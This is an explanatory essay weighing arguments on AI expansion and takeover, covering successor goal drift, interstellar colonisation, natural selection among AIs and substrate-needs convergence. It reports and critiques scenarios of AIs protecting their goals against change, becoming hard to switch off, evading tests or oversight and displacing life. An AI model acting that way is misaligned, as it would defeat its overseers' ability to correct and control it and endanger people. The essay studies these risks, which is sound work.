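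An AI can't produce a more capable successor by copying itself exactly. Salib argues that such a successor would threaten the AI that built it for the same reasons that advanced AI might threaten people.

Imagine that developers reward an AI for making paperclips, but it learns to value bending metal into paperclip shapes. It uses the same reward to train a successor, which discovers that casting paperclips is more efficient and learns to value casting. The successor makes more paperclips, but the first AI never valued paperclips themselves, so by its standards the successor is a failure. Salib expects the successor to protect its new goals, so it would not want to switch to valuing bending.

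Salib describes an experiment with a similar result. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, always giving it more chests than keys. When they then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

Salib expects AIs to recognise this danger before they can improve themselves, and to find making a safe successor harder than doing either. If so, an AI would stop at roughly human level until it knew how to pass on its goals. Progress could continue if people kept building better AIs, as they have so far. Today's models write much of the code for their successors, so they either have no goals they want to protect or don't act on the threat.

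*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues the opposite, that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. Whether an AI should take the risk probably depends on how well it is already doing. Suppose it expects to achieve 90 per cent of what it wants if it builds a successor that shares its goals, and nothing if the successor's goals drift. It should accept up to an 89 per cent risk of drift if it expects to achieve only 10 per cent without a successor, but no more than 11 per cent if it already expects to achieve 80 per cent.

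A secure singleton would therefore have good reason to be cautious, while an AI losing a race might gamble. Salib thinks AIs could agree not to race, perhaps by showing each other their code. But they would have to understand the code, and the same difficulty makes it hard for them to merge.

### Waiting for a reply

Distance makes it harder for a single decision-maker to stay in control. No signal travels faster than light, so a central AI has to wait for news to reach it and then for its orders to arrive. The last column of this table shows how long a person would take to do the thinking that an AI running 10,000 times faster could do while waiting for a reply.

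| From Earth to | Signal one way | Signal and reply | Human thinking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opposite side of the Earth | 0.07 seconds | 0.13 seconds | 22 minutes |
| The Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 7 hours |
| Mars at its farthest | 22 minutes | 45 minutes | 10 months |
| Neptune | 4 hours | 8 hours | 9 years |
| The nearest star | 4.2 years | 8.5 years | 85,000 years |
| The Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million years | 5 million years | 50 billion years |

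On Earth, the delay is only a nuisance, because an AI could make urgent decisions locally and leave the rest to the centre. For a fast AI, running Mars from Earth would be more like governing India from London in the age of sail, when a letter and its reply could take most of a year. London could govern India, but only by leaving many decisions to officials there.

Central command stops working between stars. If an outpost at the nearest star rebelled, the news would take 4.2 years to reach the centre, and ships sent at half the speed of light would take another 8.5 years to arrive. If the outpost's economy doubled every year, as Binder thinks a fully automated one could on Earth, it would be more than 6,000 times as large by the time the ships got there. A singleton spread over several stars could be a single decision-maker only in the sense that its parts all shared the same goals and followed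 the same plan.

### The cost of reaching other galaxies

Spreading that far could still take few resources. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimate what it would take to send probes to every galaxy within reach. Machines would first take Mercury apart to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Each new collector would power more mining, so the work would take only about 31 years. The swarm would then power launchers that fired the probes. Each probe would carry a 30-gram self-copying machine and a rocket to slow it down on arrival.

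| Share of light speed | Rocket for slowing down | Galaxies within reach | Time to power all the launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Fission | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Fusion | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

Nobody knows how to build a 30-gram machine like this. If the machines weighed 500 tonnes, powering the launches would take about 900 to 11,400 years, which is still short compared with the journeys. Armstrong and Sandberg say the weakest parts of the design are their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency. If space contained ten times as much dangerous dust, probes would have difficulty getting beyond our local group of galaxies.

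Because the probes fly straight to distant galaxies instead of hopping from star to star, two or three generations of machines could settle nearly every star, which gives their goals far fewer chances to change. If each generation had a 1 per cent chance of its goals changing, about 97 per cent of colonies would still have the original goals after three generations. After a hundred generations of short hops, only 37 per cent would, and fewer still if the copies with changed goals spread faster.

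But 1 per cent of 116 million galaxies is more than a million, so a singleton could still have many rebels. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a civilisation worried about breakaway groups could get everywhere first and leave "police probes" in most of the universe, even if it had no other use for the space. So an AI with modest goals might expand just to stay in control. Each police probe would be another machine whose goals could drift.

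Once the expansion of the universe cut distant colonies off from each other, they would be many singletons instead of one, even if they all still had the same goal.

### Colonisation without a singleton

If nobody controls the process, the fastest colonists may decide how it goes. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models colonists who travel between "oases" such as stars. Whoever reaches an oasis first keeps it, builds up resources there and then launches "seeds" towards other oases. Hanson assumes that colonists differ in what they want and can act on it, and that the process lasts long enough for the fastest to take over the frontier. From one generation to the next, the number of colonies at the frontier grows by a factor of

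seeds launched ÷ seeds needed for one to survive

At the very front, the average number of surviving seeds per colony has to equal 1. If a colony could launch 2,000 seeds and one in 1,000 survived, the number of colonies would double with each generation. Some colonists could then leave sooner with fewer seeds and pull ahead of the rest, and this would continue until the number of colonies at the front stopped growing. The leaders therefore sacrifice everything else for speed, and nearly all of their seeds die on the way.

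A singleton could prevent this race, and Hanson (2008) says our descendants' behaviour will depend on how strongly they coordinate. Armstrong and Sandberg object that the earlier model assumes short hops, which give the fastest colonists many generations to outcompete the others. *Space races*, a later paper, accepts that their long-range model does not optimise for speed, so competition between colonists might lead to different strategies.

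Even an uncontrolled race might not use up everything in its path. In Hanson's model, few colonists stay far behind the front, and those who do are in a hurry to catch up. The colonists could leave behind large, quiet regions full of unused resources, with an occasional inhabited star like ours inside them.

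## Could competition produce expansion even if no AI wanted it?

In Hanson's model, the fastest colonists eventually fill the frontier, whatever most of the first colonists wanted. Something similar could happen among AIs on Earth. If some AIs gain computing power and copy themselves faster than others, they will become more common, even if none of them values growth. This argument requires a population of competing AIs, but it doesn't rely on instrumental convergence.

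### How selection could work on AIs

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that evolution does not depend on biology. It happens in any population that meets three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970:

- *Variation*: members of the population differ.
- *Retention*: later versions resemble earlier ones.
- *Differential fitness*: some variants spread faster than others.

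Web browsers meet all three conditions because they differ, each version builds on the last, and people install some far more often than others. Chrome has no desires, but it still spread. Internet Explorer lost its users to browsers such as Chrome, and Microsoft then built a new browser on the technology behind Chrome.

Hendrycks expects AIs to meet the conditions too. Armies, companies and private users want different things from an AI, so developers will make many kinds. New models inherit code, data and methods from old ones. People then copy the AIs that do well and drop the rest.

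Some traits that help an AI spread, such as accuracy, are harmless, but others give it more resources or make it harder to control. Suppose a company has one AI that it can easily switch off and another that runs its payroll, orders and accounts. The company is more likely to keep the second when it next cuts costs. Similarly, an AI told only to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than a competitor's AI told never to break it, so it will probably make more money, and other companies will copy it.

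Expansion doesn't require a motive. Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps an AI spread at others' expense, and in that sense a lancet liver fluke is selfish. This parasite makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and becomes the fluke's next host. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), an AI that takes people's jobs may have no concept of a human. A popular chatbot already gains computing power without trying to, because its developer buys more chips to meet demand.

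### How a small advantage adds up

Hendrycks justifies the three conditions with an equation that George Price published in 1970. Let z be the strength of some trait in an AI, and w the number of copies that the AI leaves. From one generation to the next, the average of z changes by

Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

where w̄ is the average number of copies. The first term is positive if AIs with more of the trait leave more copies. The second covers changes to the trait during copying, and is zero if every copy is exact.

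Suppose half of all AIs take any spare computing power they find (z = 1) and the others don't (z = 0). The takers leave 1.1 copies each on average, and the others leave 1. The covariance between z and the number of copies is 0.025, and the mean number of copies, w̄, is 1.05. The takers' share therefore rises by 0.025/1.05, from 50 per cent to about 52.4 per cent.

Small gains like this compound. If takers leave a fraction s more copies than the others, then after n generations

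takers ÷ others = starting ratio × (1 + s)ⁿ

The table shows what happens if only one AI in a thousand is a taker at the start.

| Advantage per generation (s) | Generations until half are takers | Generations until 99.9% are takers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 694 | 1,388 |
| 10% | 73 | 145 |
| 50% | 17 | 34 |

For humans, 694 generations would last more than 17,000 years. The same number would take 58 years if developers replaced their AIs every month, and less than two years if AIs copied and altered themselves every day.

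The calculation assumes that the advantage lasts, but a new law or a change in the market could end it. The AIs that take nothing can also keep growing in number while their share falls, as long as there are enough chips and electricity for everyone. They die out only if the two kinds compete for something limited.

### Who decides which AIs spread?

*The Selfish Machine* quotes an objection from the AI pioneer Yann LeCun. He thinks that animals evolved a survival instinct but AIs did not go through natural selection, so their intelligence can "serve whatever goals we set for it". This may be true of an AI when it leaves the laboratory, but Hendrycks is more concerned with what happens over many generations of competing AIs.

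People could also select AIs for good behaviour, much as they bred wolves into dogs. Hendrycks doubts that this would be enough, because people under pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive. A government that expects certain defeat without autonomous weapons may well accept a 10 per cent chance of losing control of them. Tests can also backfire. Volkswagen responded to American emissions tests by installing software that cut its cars' emissions only during the tests. Similarly, developers who delete every AI they catch misbehaving could end up with AIs that are good at avoiding detection.

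These are real dangers, but they don't show that selection will favour AIs that take resources. A company whose AI stole from its customers would probably switch to another AI, and courts can make theft unprofitable. Which traits selection favours depends on what buyers can see and what the law punishes. Hendrycks's three conditions don't settle that, though he says that once they hold, the only question left is how strong selection will be. *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reasonably asks for a model like those that biologists and economists use before anyone draws such extreme conclusions.

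### Spreading without ruling

An AI can spread without ruling anyone. Hendrycks points out that an AI hoarding power may do worse than one that uses it to create other AIs, preferably slightly different ones so that a single weakness can't destroy them all. This would probably produce a growing population of AIs with none in charge.

Hendrycks also suggests that AIs able to edit their own values would have to give up every value except spreading, or lose to those that did. He calls this *fitness convergence*. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* similarly argues that an AI that doesn't waste resources on paperclips would get better at surviving and eventually displace paperclip maximisers.

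The waste could be very small, though. Suppose two AIs start at the same size and can each double every year, but one uses 1 per cent of its growth to make paperclips. The other would take about 460 years to become ten times as large as the paperclip maker. A paperclip maximiser could avoid even this loss by making no paperclips until it had beaten its rivals. Until then, it would grow exactly as fast as an AI that valued only growth, so competition wouldn't favour either. Competition may therefore produce AIs that all act as if they want to expand, but that doesn't determine what the winner would do afterwards.

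### Substrate-needs convergence

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen apply selection to the parts of an AI as well as to whole AIs. Their theory, *substrate-needs convergence*, concerns AIs that could maintain themselves, and all the mines and factories they depend on, without people. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a series of posts explaining the theory, argues that such an AI would gradually evolve towards expanding itself and would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for living things, and that the only protection would be never to build it.

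Will Petillo breaks the argument into nine steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, without saying whether he believes it. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. No system can foresee everything it will cause, and an AI that keeps repairing and rebuilding itself will constantly have effects it didn't expect.
2. Some of its new parts will happen to act in ways that produce more parts like them.
3. These parts will become more common than parts that only serve the AI's original goals.
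4. Preventing this would take more control than any system could ever have.
5. Machines need conditions that living things can't survive, and they will outcompete living things, so life will die out as a side effect.

"Parts" here include software as well as hardware. Chips and motors wear out, so the AI has to keep making new ones, and any design or piece of code that makes its own reproduction more likely will spread. Ellen compares this to toxoplasma, a parasite that gets from rats into cats, its next host, by making rats lose their fear of cats. The rat is far cleverer than the parasite but can't stop it. Unlike a parasite, a growth-promoting part might also help the AI survive.

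Living things and machines need different conditions. To make a chip, a factory has to melt silicon at about 1,400°C and use chemicals that would kill a person. The finished chip can work at temperatures and pressures that would kill us too. Whatever helps machines multiply would therefore tend to make the environment worse for living things, even if the AI didn't plan this and had started out caring about people.

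The theory predicts that machines will replace living things, not that an AI will take them over as tools. Ellen expects such an AI to have no use for people except as a source of matter and energy. That is plausible only if machines become better at nearly everything. Until then, an AI that keeps useful organisms such as yeast has an advantage over one that doesn't.

One critic suggests that an AI could avoid the problem by moving onto living tissue. Ellen replies that an AI built like us, down to its proteins and cells, would no longer be artificial, so the argument would not cover it. If the AI used tissue in standardised, interchangeable parts, as computers use chips, the argument would still apply. Petillo adds that in a hybrid, the conflict between machine and organism would continue inside one individual.

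This reply defends the theory by narrowing it. An AI that ran on living cells might still spread through every forest and ocean, but substrate-needs convergence gives no reason to expect that.

### Can a single system evolve?

Several critics object that evolution needs competitors, which a single AI in full control would not have. Landry and Ellen answer that the AI is itself a population, because it consists of a huge number of parts that vary and wear out. A population can evolve inside one individual. Petillo gives the example of cancer, in which some of the body's cells multiply at the expense of the rest.

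But most machine parts are less independent than cells. A cell copies itself, whereas a motor design spreads only if the AI orders more of those motors. As long as the AI orders whichever motor best serves its goals, selection among motors helps the AI achieve those goals. The theory is more convincing for software that can copy itself, or for factories that choose their own suppliers.

Cancer rates are also evidence that control over a system's parts can keep up with its size. Elephants have far more cells than people but seem to get cancer less often. One likely reason is that they have about 20 copies of a gene that stops damaged cells from multiplying, while people have one. An AI could design defences like this in advance.

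### Does error correction have to be perfect?

An AI that checks its copies for changes doesn't have to catch every one. Suppose a harmful variant leaves a fraction s more copies than normal parts do, and that the AI catches a fraction c of those copies in each generation. The variant loses ground if

(1 + s) × (1 − c) < 1

If the variant multiplied 10 per cent faster than normal parts, the AI would need to catch only one copy in ten. Even if it multiplied twice as fast, catching slightly more than half would be enough. New variants would keep appearing, but they would stay rare.

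Landry and Ellen reply that an AI can't remove what it can't recognise. Stored copies don't help, because they can't show what a learning system should have learned. For a variant the AI can't detect, c is zero, so correction would leave those variants to spread, much as emissions tests favoured Volkswagen's cheating software.

This is a serious reply, but it doesn't show that undetectable variants would do much harm. A variant that pushed the climate towards what machines need would have visible effects. The AI could respond to those effects without knowing which part had caused them.

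In the comments on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, one reader argues that small errors need not build up, because a careful system can keep backups and avoid working at the limit of its abilities. A defender of the theory answers that Boeing and its regulator had good reason to be careful after two 737 Max planes crashed, but a door panel still came off another Max in flight. Yet the missing panel didn't make other panels more likely to fall off, and the regulator grounded similar planes until airlines had inspected them. Errors spread only if they multiply faster than anyone fixes them. The theory's defenders say selection would make errors multiply that fast, but the Boeing case can't show that it would.

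Petillo asks whether the world is more like a gas, where the random movements of atoms average out, or like three bodies orbiting one another, where tiny errors in a forecast keep growing. Even a system where errors grow can be controllable. Engineers can steer a space probe to Pluto, though the Sun and planets all pull on it, by measuring its course and correcting it along the way. But they need to know where the probe should be, and an AI with a vague goal, such as human flourishing, would find it harder to tell when it was off course.

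Petillo and his readers agree that the argument depends mainly on the claim that no system could have enough control. His post leaves out the proof. When a reader asked where to find it, a defender said the reasoning was long and unfamiliar, and asked for patience. Without a proof that others can check, the claim is only a conjecture.

### Centuries, or longer than the Sun will last?

Landry estimates that an AI of this kind would take less than 500 years to wipe out life across the planet. Ellen argues that it would evolve much faster than organisms did because factories can make new hardware in days or months, software copies itself almost instantly, and the AI would start with technology people had already developed.

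Ellen also points to energy use, which has grown roughly exponentially for about a thousand years. If it kept growing like this, waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years. Reaching that temperature in 400 years would take growth of about 3 per cent a year from today's level. This is a good argument that growth on Earth can't continue forever, but it isn't evidence of how fast selection works. An AI would also have a strong reason to stop before the heat destroyed its own factories.

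One critic expects an AI to correct errors so well that selection would have no measurable effect in the solar system before the Sun dies. Ellen admits to not having calculated the rates, and the critic hasn't either, so both timescales are little more than guesses.

Even excellent protection can fail over a long enough period. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* describes a barrier between machines and living things, and argues that it would have to be perfect forever, because machines that could consume all life could get through a single pinhole. If the chance of a breach were one in a million each year, the barrier would have a 99.95 per cent chance of lasting 500 years but only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. However, a breach would be fatal only if nobody could contain it.

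An AI that cared about people might also foresee the danger and shut itself down. One reader compares it to a kind villager who learns that he will turn into a werewolf at the next full moon. The reply is that the AI might have stopped caring by the time it found out, or might care more about other goals. It could stop caring before it found out if its goals changed quickly, but it would have plenty of time to notice a change that took centuries.

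### Would a singleton escape selection?

A 2026 post, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, mainly argues that AIs that value intelligence for its own sake will tend to beat AIs with a simple, fixed goal. An AI that wants paperclips, for example, has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes, which slows it down. The post also argues that even an AI without rivals would remain under pressure, because it would have to repair itself, control its descendants and watch for threats it couldn't fully predict.

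The post's author has since compared such a singleton to Rome and the British Empire, which dominated their own worlds but still had to adapt. On this view, a singleton has to keep becoming more intelligent, or it will break up and selection will start again among the pieces.

The comparison with empires is weak because Rome and Britain had rivals beyond their borders, while a singleton has none within its domain. It may have very hard problems to solve, but selection requires an alternative that does better. If nobody can replace a singleton, it can go on managing its territory badly for a very long time. The author is probably right about what would happen after a break-up, but that doesn't make a break-up likely. The author also accepts that the post's view would be "much less comforting" if a singleton locked in a simple goal before selection could act.

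It is also unclear whether selection favours intelligence. One reader of the post notes that ants are enormously successful, and suggests that huge numbers of simple AIs might outcompete a few clever ones by copying themselves and changing faster. The author answers that ants aren't competing with us to rule the universe, and that we could change their surroundings faster than they could adapt. If the reader is right, competition could still fill the world with machines, but they might be nothing like the far-sighted planners that Omohundro and Bostrom described.

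### Ending the competition

Hendrycks thinks people could weaken selection through unprecedented cooperation between companies and countries. He also proposes an "AI Leviathan", a large group of AIs that would work with people against any AI that tried to seize power. The name comes from Thomas Hobbes's idea of a state strong enough to keep the peace. The plan would fail if one AI became stronger than all the others combined, and it would be a disaster if the group turned against us.

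If the Leviathan could defeat every challenger, it would be a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense, even though it contained many agents. Competition makes expansion more likely because an AI that holds back loses ground to others that don't. A singleton could hold back without losing ground, so it would expand only if its own goals or fears gave it a reason to.

The outcome therefore depends on when a singleton forms. If one formed early, it could stop the competition before selection had much effect. If it formed after a long race, most of the surviving AIs would already be good at gaining resources. The winner would probably be one of them, and it would no longer have rivals to restrain it.
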